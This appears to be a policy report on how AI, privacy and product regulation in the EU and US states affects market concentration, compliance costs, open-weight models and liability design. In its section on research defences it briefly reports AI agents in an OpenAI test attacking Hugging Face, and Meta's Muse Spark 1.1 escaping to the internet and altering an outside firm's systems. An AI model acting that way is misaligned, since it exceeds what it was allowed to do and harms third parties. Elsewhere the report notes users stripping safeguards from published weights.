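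The control group in this comparison is imperfect. If an investor moved money from a Berlin startup to one in Boston, Europe lost a deal and America gained one, so the gap grew by two. In *How Does Privacy Regulation Affect Transatlantic Venture Investment*, Jia, Jin and colleagues (2025) later separated the investors by location. Deals led by American investors fell by 20.6%, while deals by EU investors fell by 13%, which was not statistically significant. American investors also joined more deals as junior partners of European ones. This suggests that much of the problem was uncertainty about how regulators would apply the law, because a fixed cost would have reduced a startup's value just as much for a local investor.

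### What these studies do not count

Janßen and colleagues state that their estimate of lost value leaves out any gain in privacy. Before the GDPR, about 50% of new apps asked for at least one sensitive permission, such as access to a user's location or contacts. Afterwards about 44% did, though the share had already been falling. If an app made money by selling users' locations, its closure may have been an intended effect of the law.

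*Economic research on privacy regulation* (Johnson, 2023) reviews the wider literature, including Johnson's own work on vendors. Most of the studies it covers found that the GDPR hurt companies, especially small ones. One exception is a survey of German firms, in which larger companies seemed more likely to report that data protection affected their innovation, whether positively or negatively. Johnson acknowledges that economists may have neglected the law's intended benefits. One attempt to estimate their monetary value asked Polish students what they would pay for four of the law's rights, and arrived at €6.50 per person per month. Students' answers about hypothetical payments are weak evidence, but even a small fraction of that sum would be worth billions of euros a year across the EU's hundreds of millions of residents.

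*Data, Privacy Laws and Firm Production* (Demirer, Jiménez Hernández and colleagues, 2024) uses records from a global cloud provider to study the effects of the GDPR, the EU's privacy law. After the law took effect, EU companies came to store 26% less data and process 15% less than comparable American companies, which a privacy advocate would call a success. The paper estimates that the law made data 22% more expensive for companies but raised their total production costs by only 0.1% to 0.6%, because most of them spend little on data. That average understates the increase for companies whose product is mostly data, including many AI companies.

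*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) adds that compliance costs appear in company accounts and benefits to the public do not, so companies lobby against the costs while nobody lobbies for the benefits. This also affects the research, since economists have ready access to data on investment but not on privacy. The GDPR studies are good evidence that a conduct rule can reduce the number of small firms, but they cannot show whether the benefits justified that loss.

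### Compute as a rival explanation

AI development would be concentrated even without regulation. In *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models*, a Brookings Institution paper, Vipra and Korinek (2023) argue that the most capable models tend towards natural monopoly, a market that one company can serve more cheaply than several. Training such a model costs a great deal, but serving one more customer costs very little, so the company with the most customers has the lowest average cost. Computing power, data and skilled researchers are also scarce. Brookings receives money from Microsoft, Google, Meta and Amazon, but the paper suggests regulating the leading developers somewhat like public utilities.

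Compliance costs little compared with a training run. A $2 million duty adds 2% to the cost of a $100 million run, the figure Hammond used when he argued that safety tests would not be a meaningful barrier. A company that can raise $100 million can raise another $2 million, so the duty excludes no company that the cost of training hasn't already excluded. If only three companies end up building frontier AI, the cost of compute will explain that much better than the cost of compliance.

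Vipra and Korinek expect intense competition behind the frontier, where compliance costs can matter a great deal. If a startup spends $50,000 adapting an open-weight model for dentists, the same $2 million duty is 40 times its development budget. The risk therefore comes mainly from rules that apply to everyone who deploys AI, such as the impact assessments in Texas bill HB 1709, which exempted small businesses for this reason. Johnson's review mentions a survey in which AI startups said the GDPR had made them hire staff, move resources and delete data.

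The two causes can also reinforce each other. A startup that cannot afford to document its own model can rent one from a large developer that supplies the documents, and a hospital worried about liability may prefer that developer for the same reason that websites preferred Google. Thousands of AI products would still exist, but more of them would run on the same few models.

### Who pays under the state frontier laws

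Legislators in California, New York and Illinois have tried to put the burden on large developers alone. California's SB 53 applies to developers that train a model with more than 10^26 operations. Its fullest duties, such as publishing and following a safety framework, apply only to those that, together with their affiliates, also earned more than $500 million in the previous year. Developers must report serious safety incidents to the state within 15 days. Smaller developers above the compute threshold have lighter duties, such as publishing basic information about a new model.

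New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also sets its revenue threshold at $500 million and allows 72 hours to report an incident. Illinois's SB 315 takes effect the same day and will require yearly independent audits from 2028. All three laws depend partly on a model's size or abilities, but the revenue threshold makes them resemble the rules on firms that Ball and Ramakrishnan proposed.

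A company earning $500 million would spend at most 0.4% of its revenue on a duty that costs $2 million. Startups, universities and volunteers below the compute threshold pay nothing directly. The companies that do pay are a handful of rich laboratories, several of which published safety frameworks before any law required it. Fixed compliance costs alone therefore give almost nobody a reason to leave the market.

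The revenue threshold misses some developers that a safety advocate would want to cover. A laboratory can raise billions from investors and train a powerful model before it sells anything, so it would have the lighter duties even though its model could be as dangerous as a competitor's. Lawmakers could base the threshold on research spending instead, but that would put the heavier duties on the well-funded newcomers that might challenge the leading companies.

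Laws in many different states are a more serious problem for companies just above the line. If fifty states each passed a law that required $2 million a year of separate work, the total would be $100 million a year, or 20% of revenue for a company earning $500 million. Real laws overlap, and a company can often satisfy several by following the strictest, so the cost would be far lower. But every difference in a definition or deadline adds some work, and the expense would be negligible for a company earning $100 billion.

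Audits are likely to cost more than publishing a document, but they may be the part that improves safety. In *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance*, Burnat and Davidson (2026) model an AI vendor whose customers cannot easily switch. The vendor meets visible requirements, such as documentation, but does less to prevent harm than would be best for society, because regulators rarely get evidence against it. In their example, harm occurs 60% of the time if the vendor does nothing. With customers locked in and no independent audits, the vendor cuts this to 37%. When customers can switch easily and auditors have their own access, it falls to zero. The numbers are illustrative, but the mechanism is plausible. Even a cheap paperwork rule could strain small firms' budgets without making people much safer.

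### Capture or sincere concern

Several large developers have asked for regulation, which makes some people suspicious. In 1971 the economist George Stigler argued that industries often acquire regulation and run it for their own benefit, a pattern economists call regulatory capture. A company that can easily afford to comply with a rule may welcome it if its smaller rivals cannot. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* notes an "uncomfortable fit" between Stigler's theory and the GDPR, which was meant to protect people's rights but whose costs fell hardest on small firms.

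In October 2025, David Sacks, who advises President Trump on AI, accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and blamed it for a wave of state laws that he said hurt startups. The investor Marc Andreessen had made a broader version of the argument in 2023, borrowing the economist Bruce Yandle's phrase "bootleggers and Baptists". Baptists supported bans on Sunday alcohol sales for moral reasons, and bootleggers supported them because the bans increased their sales of illegal liquor. Andreessen thought some of the executives calling for AI rules were bootleggers.

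Companies can gain from a law they did not write. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that large companies can pay for better lobbying and so shape a rule's details and later interpretation. It uses California's 2018 privacy law as an example. Early drafts defined personal information so broadly that they threatened many small advertising firms, but dominant platforms could still argue that the law did not cover them. In its assessment, the state expected small firms to bear a disproportionate share of the costs.

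Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied to Sacks that SB 53, which Anthropic had supported, exempts firms with less than $500 million in revenue. He added that Anthropic had no reason to harm startups because they are among its most important customers. The first point is strong, because a company that wanted to burden startups would not support a law that exempts them. Among the companies the law covers, a fixed compliance cost is also a smaller share of revenue for Google than for Anthropic.

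Large developers have also not acted as if they had a common plan. OpenAI and Meta opposed SB 1047, while Anthropic gave it cautious support. Researchers with no model to sell, such as the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, have given the same warnings about catastrophic risk as AI executives. Andreessen has a financial interest too, since his firm owns shares in startups that would have to comply.

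The suspicion is more reasonable when a rule would affect open-weight models. A developer that sells access to a hosted model competes with free weights, and a duty to monitor users or prevent the removal of safeguards would harm the free competitor while costing the hosted developer little. Its executives could be sincere about the danger and still profit from the rule. Sincere people also tend to recommend what they already do, and a company that voluntarily publishes a safety framework spends almost nothing extra when the law requires one.

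Someone who fears an AI race might sincerely want fewer developers, so market concentration is not clear evidence of bad faith. Vipra and Korinek point out that a market with few developers might be safer, because companies under less competitive pressure have more time for safety research, although it could also lead to capture and to widespread failures when one model breaks.

Companies' motives are hard to prove, but legislators can look at how companies respond when a bill is amended. A developer worried mainly about catastrophe would likely support a threshold that spares startups and accept audits that are expensive for itself. A developer seeking protection from competitors would likely want a lower threshold, or duties that only a hosted model can meet.

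## What did the early EU AI Act debate predict about concentration, and what followed?

Between 2021 and 2023, economists, lobbyists and open-source developers made fairly specific predictions about which companies the EU's AI Act would shut out of the market. Enough has happened since to check some of those predictions, although the Act's most expensive duties do not apply until December 2027.

### How a law about uses came to cover models

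The European Commission's April 2021 proposal dealt almost entirely with uses of AI. It banned a few, such as social scoring by governments, and required companies to tell people when they were dealing with a chatbot. The heavy duties applied only to "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants, scores borrowers or marks exams. A company that put such a system on the market had to manage its risks, check the training data, keep records, arrange for human oversight and test its accuracy.

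Whether a system was high-risk depended mostly on its intended purpose, the use its provider had in mind. This works for a CV-screening program, but a large language model has no such purpose. Boine and Rolnick (2023), in *General Purpose AI systems in the AI Act*, compared trying to cover these models to fitting a square peg into a round hole. Under the Commission's draft, the developer of a general-purpose model would have had almost no duties, while a company that adapted the model to screen CVs would have been responsible for the finished system, including training data it had never seen.

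Lawmakers had two simple ways to regulate large models, and both were bad. They could classify a model as high-risk because someone might use it for hiring, but that is true of almost any large model. Or they could wait until someone did, which would leave the company that had made most of the technical decisions with no duties.

Member states' governments, which negotiate through the Council of the EU, changed their position more than once. In late 2021 Slovenia, which then chaired the Council, added the first article on general-purpose AI, according to the Future of Life Institute's *General Purpose AI and the AI Act* (2022). By the summer of 2022 the Council's draft would have applied much of the high-risk regime to developers of general-purpose models. In December 2022, just after the launch of ChatGPT, the Council kept that approach but left the Commission to work out the details later.

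In March 2023, the European Parliament's two lead negotiators proposed treating systems like ChatGPT as high-risk whenever they wrote complex texts without human oversight. Axel Voss, a conservative member, objected that this "would make numerous activities high-risk that are not risky at all". By June, Parliament had settled on separate duties for "foundation models", its name for models that people can adapt to many tasks.

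In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy tried to remove those duties. Euractiv (2023) reported that they wanted codes of conduct with no sanctions at first, which they called "mandatory self-regulation". Parliament's negotiators had already walked out of one meeting over the issue. The two sides reached a deal in December, and the final Act has a chapter on general-purpose models. Europe thus moved from use-level toward model-level regulation, the reverse of the change Dean Ball expects over time.

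### Two estimates from the same study

The Commission had paid for a cost estimate by the Centre for European Policy Studies (CEPS), a Brussels think tank, and two consultancies. Renda, Arroyo and colleagues (2021), in *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence*, took an AI product that costs €170,000 to develop and added up the cost of the work each requirement would create. The total was €29,277, about 17% of the development cost. They lowered the estimate for 2025 by about 36%, because companies already did some of the work and would get faster at the rest.

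A quality management system, the set of written procedures a company uses to keep its products compliant, was a separate expense. Renda and colleagues, the Commission's own consultants, estimated that a new one would cost €193,000 to €330,000 to set up and €71,400 a year to maintain. They predicted some concentration, warning that the system could act as an entry barrier for companies in lightly regulated industries and dampen competition. Their estimates excluded outside lawyers, who charged between €250 and €1,600 an hour.

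The Center for Data Innovation, part of a pro-industry think tank in Washington, drew a much more alarming figure from the same study. Mueller's *AI Act Would Cost the EU Economy €31 Billion Over 5 Years* also predicted that AI investment would fall by almost 20%. He calculated that a small business with a turnover of €10 million would pay up to €400,000 for one high-risk product, or about 40% of its profits.

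The think tank CEPS replied in *Clarifying the costs for the EU's AI Act* (2021) that Mueller had probably multiplied the 17% by all investment in AI, although the main duties would apply to only about 10% of systems. It said he had also ignored the work that companies do anyway, and had counted whole sectors, such as education, where the draft covered only particular uses, such as assessing students. Correcting the first two mistakes cuts the €31 billion to about €2 billion, since 10% of it is €3.1 billion and the work companies do anyway reduces that by 36%.

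The 10% was itself a guess. In 2023 the German initiative appliedAI classified 106 AI systems that companies might use, and found that 18% were high-risk and another 40% were unclear. At 18%, the corrected total would be about €3.6 billion, or about €11.5 billion if every unclear system were also high-risk. These figures are rough because they treat a share of systems as a share of spending, but they support Mueller's remark in ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is 'High Risk'* (2021) that the debate depended on how much of AI the law would treat as high-risk.

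Mueller's figure for small firms holds up better than his total. It nearly equals the highest cost of setting up a quality management system (€330,000) and running it for a year (€71,400). CEPS objected that only a company without such a system would pay the full amount, but a startup selling its first CV-screening program is such a company. Commission staff had left the cost out because they assumed most makers of AI systems already had a quality management system, which is more plausible for a medical device manufacturer than for a software company with ten employees.

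### Predictions about open-source models

Alex Engler of the Brookings Institution criticized the Council's draft in *The EU's attempt to regulate open-source AI is counterproductive* (2022). He saw two legal risks for anyone who published a model. Regulators in different countries might interpret the duties differently, and a company whose product had caused a disaster might try to shift the blame by suing the developers of the free model it had used. The draft exempted developers who banned misuse and prevented it, but nobody can prevent misuse of a model after publishing it.

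Engler expected fewer groups to publish models as a result, leaving the field to large companies that sell access through their own servers. Very few non-profit groups were building large language models at the time. One of them, a collaboration of more than 900 researchers, was especially exposed to European law because it had trained its Bloom model on a French government supercomputer. Engler wanted lawmakers to return to the original plan of regulating uses such as hiring, which would cover open models once someone used them for those purposes.

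LAION, a German non-profit that publishes training data for image models, made a similar prediction about Parliament's draft in April 2023. In *An Open Letter to the European Parliament*, LAION and its supporters, including well-known European computer scientists, argued that treating all foundation models as high-risk could make it "difficult or impossible" to develop open ones in Europe and could entrench large proprietary companies.

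The most detailed objections came that July in EleutherAI's *Supporting Open Source and Open Science in the EU AI Act*, a joint paper with Hugging Face, GitHub and three other organisations. Parliament wanted developers to have a quality management system, which assumes a finished product and staff who know the law. A volunteer project usually has neither. Parliament also wanted developers to record their energy use, which only the owner of the computers can measure, and to keep documents for ten years. EleutherAI had spent nearly three years as an informal group of volunteers, with no legal entity that could take on such a duty. The signatories proposed basic duties for every foundation model and heavier ones for models that were commercially deployed or above some threshold, rather than a complete exemption.

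### The case against sparing developers

The AI Now Institute, a research group that studies the social effects of AI, published the opposite warning in April 2023. In *Five considerations to guide the regulation of "General Purpose AI"*, Gebru, Hanna, Kak and colleagues (2023) argued that if lawmakers regulated only the uses of a model, the burden would fall on the companies that built products with it, which could not inspect the training data or correct a bias in the underlying model. The model's developers, many of them among the largest companies in the world, were able to do both.

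Gebru and colleagues particularly objected to an exception in the Council's text that relieved a developer of its duties if its instructions ruled out all high-risk uses and it had no good reason to expect misuse. They predicted that developers would add a standard disclaimer and stop checking, much as companies protect themselves with privacy notices that nobody reads.

Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate influence in Brussels, reports in *Byte by byte* (2023) that Microsoft told the Commission in March 2023 that regulation should focus on "the risk of the applications and not on the technology", and that OpenAI had made the same argument earlier. Industry groups and companies accounted for 84 of the 97 meetings on AI that senior Commission officials held that year. Two large developers therefore favoured regulating uses, as did Engler, who feared the power of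 large developers.

Engler and Gebru's group could both be right. Engler was concerned with competition between developers, where a duty on every model hurts volunteers most, while Gebru's group was concerned with developers and their customers, where rules that cover only uses leave the customer with the work and the legal risk. Hugging Face's policy director, Irene Solaiman, signed the AI Now brief, and three months later her company signed the open-source paper.

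Businesses made the boldest predictions. In June 2023 about 150 European companies signed a letter, started by the chairman of Airbus and others, that warned of "disproportionate compliance costs and disproportionate liability risks". Cédric O, a former French minister who was advising the new French developer Mistral AI, wrote that the rules would effectively ban European language models. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company would stop operating in the EU if it could not comply, but later withdrew the threat.

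### The rules that lawmakers enacted

The final Act, published in July 2024, gives developers of general-purpose models different duties depending on how they publish a model and how much computing power they used to train it.

| Type of model | Documentation for officials and customers | Copyright policy and public summary of training data | Risk tests, incident reports and security |
|---|---|---|---|
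| Hosted, up to 10^25 training operations | Yes | Yes | No |
| Free and open-source, up to 10^25 | No | Yes | No |
| Any model above 10^25 | Yes | Yes | Yes |

A model above the threshold, which is a tenth of California's, is presumed to pose "systemic risk". Its developer can dispute this, and the Commission can add models below the threshold. Developers of models above the threshold must test them, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the weights from theft. These duties apply to open models too.

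To count as open-source, a model must have a licence that lets anyone use, modify and distribute it, and its developer must publish the weights. In guidelines from July 2025, the Commission excluded licences that forbid commercial use or limit the number of users. Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model fails both tests in the table's second row because it took about 3.8 × 10^25 operations to train and its licence requires companies with more than 700 million monthly users to ask for permission. The exemption mainly protects researchers, volunteers and startups that give smaller models away without conditions.

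Under the guidelines, someone who modifies a model takes on the developer's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power that went into the original, and then only for the modification. A startup that spends $50,000 adapting a large model for dentists falls far below that level, but so does someone who trains away a model's safeguards. If the model is above the Act's systemic-risk threshold, its original developer has to consider the risk that someone will remove its safeguards before publishing the weights.

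A company that turns a general model into a high-risk product takes on all the duties for that product. A version of the disclaimer also remains in the Act. The supplier of a general-purpose system doesn't have to help such a company if the supplier has clearly ruled out high-risk uses. The developer of the underlying model must still document it for customers, unless the open-source exemption applies.

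Companies also gained an exemption from the high-risk category for systems that are used in a listed area, such as hiring, but do only minor work, such as a narrow procedural task. Providers judge for themselves whether a system qualifies. Parliament's legal service had criticised an earlier version for leaving too much to the provider. The exemption should lower the share of high-risk systems, and so the total cost, by an amount that nobody could have known in 2021.

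### Products that companies kept out of Europe

Europeans have several times received AI products late or not at all. The GDPR and the Digital Markets Act (DMA) are at least as important in explaining this as the AI Act, which critics often blame. The GDPR covers personal data used for training as well as data that users type in, and the DMA requires the operators of the largest platforms to open them to competitors. To work out which law explains a particular case, it helps to check when each took effect, which countries it covers, and which of the company's products it applies to.

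The early cases predate the AI Act. Italy's privacy regulator got ChatGPT switched off there for about four weeks in spring 2023, and Google kept its chatbot Bard out of the EU until July 2023 while Ireland's regulator raised privacy questions.

In July 2024 Meta said it would not release its multimodal Llama models, which handle images as well as text, in the EU, citing the "unpredictable nature of the European regulatory environment". The immediate dispute was over the GDPR. Ireland's regulator had just asked Meta to pause its plan to train on Europeans' public Facebook and Instagram posts. Meta still offered its text models in the EU, including the one above the Act's threshold, so the Act was probably not its main worry. It also planned to offer the multimodal models in Britain, where data protection law is almost identical. Meta was apparently reacting to how regulators might interpret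 the law, much as American venture investors had after 2018.

The restriction lasted. Meta's licences for its Llama 3.2 vision models and for Llama 4, released in April 2025, give no rights to people living in the EU or companies based there, although Europeans may use products that others build with the models. The Act's duties for general-purpose models were due to start four months after Llama 4 came out, so the Act may have played a part by then. The Chinese company Tencent excluded the EU, Britain and South Korea from the licences of several open-weight models and did not publicly explain why. Britain has no equivalent of the AI Act, so that law cannot be the whole reason. Such licences stop law-abiding European companies from using a model, but people willing to ignore the terms can still download a copy.

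The clearest comparison is between Apple's iPhones and Macs. In June 2024 Apple said it would delay its Apple Intelligence features in the EU because of the DMA. Mac users in the EU could turn the features on that October, while iPhone users had to wait until April 2025. The AI Act and the GDPR apply to both devices, but the DMA applied to the iPhone's operating system and not the Mac's.

In autumn 2024, OpenAI's advanced voice feature arrived in the EU about a month late, and some users blamed the Act's ban on inferring emotions in workplaces and schools. The feature was also missing at first from Britain and Switzerland, where the ban does not apply.

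The AI Act is not the best explanation for any of these cases, but the three laws can still have a combined effect. *Interplay between the AI Act and the EU digital legislative framework* (Graux, Garstka and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Parliament, concluded that each of the EU's digital laws is well targeted but that together they create significant complexity. A company that delays a product for legal reasons may not itself know which law caused the delay.

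### The code of practice and the delay

Developers can show that they meet the duties for general-purpose models by following a code of practice, which independent experts finished in July 2025. The Act kept the idea of codes from the French, German and Italian paper, but backed it with legal duties and, since August 2026, fines. About two dozen companies had signed the code by August 2025, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral, as well as small European developers such as Pleias. xAI signed only the safety chapter.

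Meta refused to sign the code, saying that it went beyond the Act and created legal uncertainty. According to Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access*, Meta had already called a draft "regulatory overreach" in a confidential paper. The same report argues that large companies had weakened the code considerably. Both complaints could be partly true, but the list of signatories does not suggest that only the largest developers can follow the code. Most of the work it requires is in the safety chapter, which covers models above the threshold.

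The EU has delayed the high-risk duties by at least a year. The Commission had asked Europe's standards bodies to turn the duties into technical standards by April 2025, but they missed that deadline and a second one in August. At the end of June 2026, the Council gave final approval to a simplification package called the Digital Omnibus on AI, as reported in EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, gives the new dates. The duties for uses such as hiring and credit scoring will apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. Those for AI built into regulated products such as lifts and medical devices will apply from 2 August 2028, a year later than planned.

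The package also eases some duties for smaller organisations and bans certain uses of AI to make sexual deepfakes and child abuse images, according to ALFIE's *EU AI Act implementation*. The bans took effect on 2 December 2026. Regulators will have to decide how far the bans reach into general image models, a problem that "nudify" bans also raise elsewhere.

Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the changes are more cosmetic than real and that Brussels has only gained time. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl (2026) see the influence of large technology companies in the package. But small firms probably gain from the delay. In October 2026 the standards bodies published their first harmonised standard for the Act, which covers quality management systems, a requirement that Renda and colleagues had identified as a barrier to entry. A startup can now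 follow a published standard instead of paying a lawyer to work out what the law requires.

### How the predictions turned out

No startup has yet had to comply with the high-risk duties, so researchers cannot measure their effect on startups, and the available figures are still forecasts. In The Parliament Magazine's *€31bn cost on Europe's Innovators*, the industry association DIGITALEUROPE puts the cost of the Act at €3.3 billion a year. That is less than a third of what Mueller expected for 2025, and about a twentieth of the association's estimate for cybersecurity laws.

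| Prediction | Result by late 2026 | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The Act will cost €31 billion by 2025 (Mueller) | Refuted | The high-risk duties had not started, and the sum applied them to nearly all AI |
| A small firm will pay up to €400,000 for a high-risk product (Mueller) | Untested | The duties start in December 2027 |
| Quality management systems will keep new firms out (Renda and colleagues) | Untested | The same |
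| Duties on all general-purpose models will suppress open ones (Engler, LAION, EleutherAI) | Untested | Lawmakers exempted most open models from the costliest duties |
| The rules will in effect prohibit European language models (Cédric O) | Refuted for the enacted Act | Mistral kept growing |
| OpenAI may leave the EU (Altman) | Refuted so far | OpenAI stayed and signed the code |
| Sparing developers will shift the burden to small deployers (Gebru and colleagues) | Partly borne out | Deployers already struggle to get documents for open models |

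Cédric O's prediction clearly failed. Mistral raised €1.7 billion in September 2025, in a round led by the Dutch manufacturer ASML, and kept publishing models. Its German rival Aleph Alpha stopped competing to build the largest models in 2024, but its founder said this was because a European language model was not enough of a business on its own. Cédric O could answer that he was criticising a stricter draft, which France helped to soften.

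The open-source developers can argue even more strongly that their warnings were correct and prevented the outcome they described. They predicted what would happen under drafts with heavy duties for every model, and lawmakers then adopted something close to the tiers they had asked for. Open development has at least continued under the final rules. In September 2025, Swiss universities published Apertus, an open model they designed to meet the Act's transparency requirements, but they had public money and a national supercomputer, which EleutherAI's volunteers did not.

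The exemption for open-source developers has made part of the AI Now prediction come true. *Simplifying European AI Regulation* (2025) reports that companies working on high-risk systems have particular trouble getting compliance information when they use open-source models. The exemption is a likely cause, because it means most open-model developers don't have to write documentation for their customers. A small company that uses an open model in its hiring software must then investigate the model itself, which gives it another reason to rent one from a large developer. The first good evidence on whether small companies choose open or rented models will come after December 2027, when companies selling such software in Europe will need that documentation.

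## Can a conduct rule be written so that it leaves models alone?

The AI Act's open-source exemption moved work to the companies that build on open models. A rule against misuse that exempts developers similarly leaves others to prevent the harm, which they sometimes cannot do.

### Duties that depend on knowledge and control

A rule can require a company to act only on misuse it knows about, and only with the means it has. Slater recommends this approach. He argues that many bills assume one company makes a product, controls its distribution and can control what happens afterwards, which is often untrue of open-source projects.

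If a rule covers only what a developer controls, a developer that publishes its weights does not have to monitor the strangers who use them. Congress took this approach in 1994, when it required telephone carriers to decrypt calls only if they had supplied the encryption and held the keys. Senator Wiener did the same when he limited SB 1047's shutdown duty to copies under the developer's control.

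Texas went further when its legislature gave up on HB 1709 in 2025 and passed HB 149, which took effect in January 2026. The law prohibits developing or deploying AI with the aim of encouraging suicide or crime, among other harms, and a company is not liable merely because someone else uses its system in a prohibited way. Since hardly any developer intends such harm, hardly any would need to change a model to comply. For the same reason, the law will probably prevent little of that harm, and it treats careless companies the same as careful ones.

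A duty based on actual knowledge rewards companies that avoid finding out about misuse. Lawmakers can cover what a company "should have known", as the Hawley–Murphy bill on AI agents does, but then developers have to look for misuse, which is much easier with a hosted model.

Control is harder to write into a rule, because a company chooses how much of it to keep. A developer has complete control of a model until it publishes the weights and almost none afterwards. If the duty depends on the control a company has when the harm occurs, publishing the weights ends the duty, which gives a developer that doesn't want to monitor its customers a reason to publish. If the duty depends on the control the company had just before publication, the developer may have to remove the dangerous ability or keep the weights private. The Dutch judges took this second approach to Tornado Cash. Slater's principle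 is compatible with either rule, so a drafter has to specify when control is assessed.

### Safe harbours for stated precautions

American copyright law protects websites from liability if they remove infringing material when the owner complains and close the accounts of repeat offenders. A 2018 Ohio law similarly gives a hacked business a defence against some data-breach lawsuits if its security programme reasonably followed a recognised standard.

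A safe harbour mainly protects careful companies from uncertainty. Winning in court cost DuPont far more than its implant business was worth, so a safe harbour helps most if a judge can apply it early in a lawsuit. It also has to protect companies from a real threat of liability. Since *Cox*, the copyright safe harbour hardly does that for internet providers.

The steps a safe harbour requires determine which models it protects. In the earlier worked example, a developer could earn $10 million from a model that carried $20 million of expected harm, and a filter costing $1 million would cut the harm to $4 million and revenue by 10%. Suppose a law protects any developer that adds the filter. The developer of a hosted model earns $8 million with the filter, whatever share of the harm it would otherwise have to pay for. It adds the filter if it would otherwise expect to pay for more than 10%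 of the harm, compared with 12.5% without the safe harbour.

If the law requires only that published weights have the filter at release, the developer spends $1 million on it, earns $9 million and owes nothing. Users then remove the filter, and the expected harm stays at $20 million. If the law requires a filter that users cannot remove, perhaps no developer of open weights could qualify. A list of required measures that included monitoring customers or closing accounts would have the same effect, and would favour hosted models without mentioning them.

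Lists of precautions also go out of date, and a company that has taken every listed step has less reason to take others. Lawmakers can have a standards body write and update the list, but the EU's missed deadlines for AI standards suggest this can be slow.

### Exemptions for openly licensed software

Legislators have defined open-source exemptions in different ways.

| Law | Who is exempt | What still applies |
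|---|---|---|
| California's age-signal law | Anyone distributing an operating system or app under a licence to copy, modify and share it | No age-signal duty |
| EU Product Liability Directive | Makers of free software supplied outside commercial activity | Liability for companies that build the software into their own products |
| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Makers of free software supplied outside commercial activity | Light duties for organisations that support software meant for commercial use |
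| EU AI Act | Developers of free models with published weights, up to 10^25 training operations | A copyright policy and a summary of training data |

The Cyber Resilience Act covers the security of software and connected devices, and most of its duties apply from December 2027. Manufacturers will have to design secure products and fix flaws. The Act does not cover volunteers who give code away, but it does cover "open-source software stewards", such as foundations that maintain free software many businesses rely on. Stewards must write a security policy, cooperate with regulators and report certain flaws that attackers are exploiting, but regulators cannot fine them. A manufacturer that builds free software into its product has to check that software and is responsible for the finished product.

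This regime treats a foundation as something between a manufacturer and a bystander. Regulators could copy it for open-weight models by asking whoever maintains a popular model to publish its test results and pass on reports of misuse, without making the maintainer liable for what strangers do with the model.

However, the regime suits security flaws better than misuse. People usually install a repair for a security flaw because they want it, but a fraudster who uses a model without safeguards will not install a version that refuses to help him. A maintainer can therefore fix a security flaw after release but can do much less about a dangerous ability.

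Each test for an exemption lets some harm through. An exemption based on the licence covers a rich company as well as a volunteer. An exemption for non-commercial activity covers a volunteer who publishes a model for making fake nude pictures of real people.

### Defences for research and testing

A researcher who tests whether a model will produce something illegal may break the law if it does. Making an image of child sexual abuse is a crime in Britain even if the purpose is to test a filter, so in November 2025 the government proposed letting approved organisations run such tests. American prosecutors have had instructions since 2022 not to charge good-faith security researchers under the main federal hacking law, but these do not stop private lawsuits.

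Another reason to protect testing is that, as Ball and Ramakrishnan point out, developers have an incentive not to look for a dangerous property if a law applies only to models that have it. A duty that depends on what the developer knows creates the same incentive. Texas's HB 149 partly avoids this by protecting a company that discovers its own violation through testing.

A defence for testing can also be too broad. The AI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 were taking part in an OpenAI test. *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (MacCarthy, 2026) describes another case, in which Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 reached the internet through a testing company's mistake and altered an outside firm's systems. A defence that covered everything done for research would protect both companies against claims by the firms they harmed.

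The AI Act excludes research, testing and development before a model or system goes on the market, except testing in real-world conditions. That limit is sensible, but it means researchers who publish weights for anyone to use get no lasting protection from the exclusion and have to rely on the open-source exemption instead.

### What happens if only deployers have duties

The drafter's simplest option is to leave developers out and regulate the companies that turn models into products. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) tested this idea with game theory, the mathematics of decisions that depend on what others will do. In its game, a developer builds a general-purpose technology and a specialist adapts it, for example for hospitals.

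The regulator announces minimum safety levels, and the two firms agree how to divide the revenue. The developer then brings the technology to a safety level *b*, and the specialist raises it to a final level *f*. In the paper's simplest example, the developer's cost is *b*², the specialist's is (*f* − *b*)², and revenue equals *f*, because customers pay more for a safer product. If either firm refuses to take part, neither earns anything.

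Suppose the firms split the revenue equally. Each then gains half a unit of revenue from an extra unit of safety. The developer invests until the next unit would cost it more than that, which happens at *b* = 0.25. The specialist adds another 0.25, so final safety is 0.5 without any rule. Working through the example with different minimums gives these results:

| Rule | Developer's safety level | Final safety | Developer's profit | Specialist's profit |
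|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
| Specialist must reach 0.49 | 0 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.005 |
| Specialist must reach 1 | 0.29 | 1.00 | 0.414 | 0 |
| Developer must reach 0.5, specialist must reach 1 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

A minimum of 0.49 lowers safety because the developer knows the specialist must meet it. The developer therefore invests nothing and collects half the revenue, while the specialist makes the whole investment and barely breaks even. In this example, any minimum between 0.375 and 0.5 lowers safety, and one just above 0.375 lowers it by almost a quarter.

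Laufer and colleagues proved that a minimum of this kind exists however the firms divide the revenue, as long as each gets some of it. They also proved that a minimum at or above the unregulated level cannot reduce safety. A strict rule on specialists alone therefore works, although it may leave them with no profit. If the minimum is too strict, which in the example means above 2, nobody builds the product.

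Setting the minimum high enough may not avoid the problem, because one law usually covers many uses. A rule that is strict for one industry can be weak for another whose products were already safer. Laufer and colleagues give an example in which a single minimum for three specialists lowered safety for two of them and total safety across all three.

The proof assumes, among other things, that costs rise with the square of the improvement, although Laufer and colleagues expect the proof to work for steeper costs too. They also simulated nearly 50,000 cases in which the firms invest in both safety and performance, and again found that weak rules on the specialist could reduce safety. They did not test the model against real companies.

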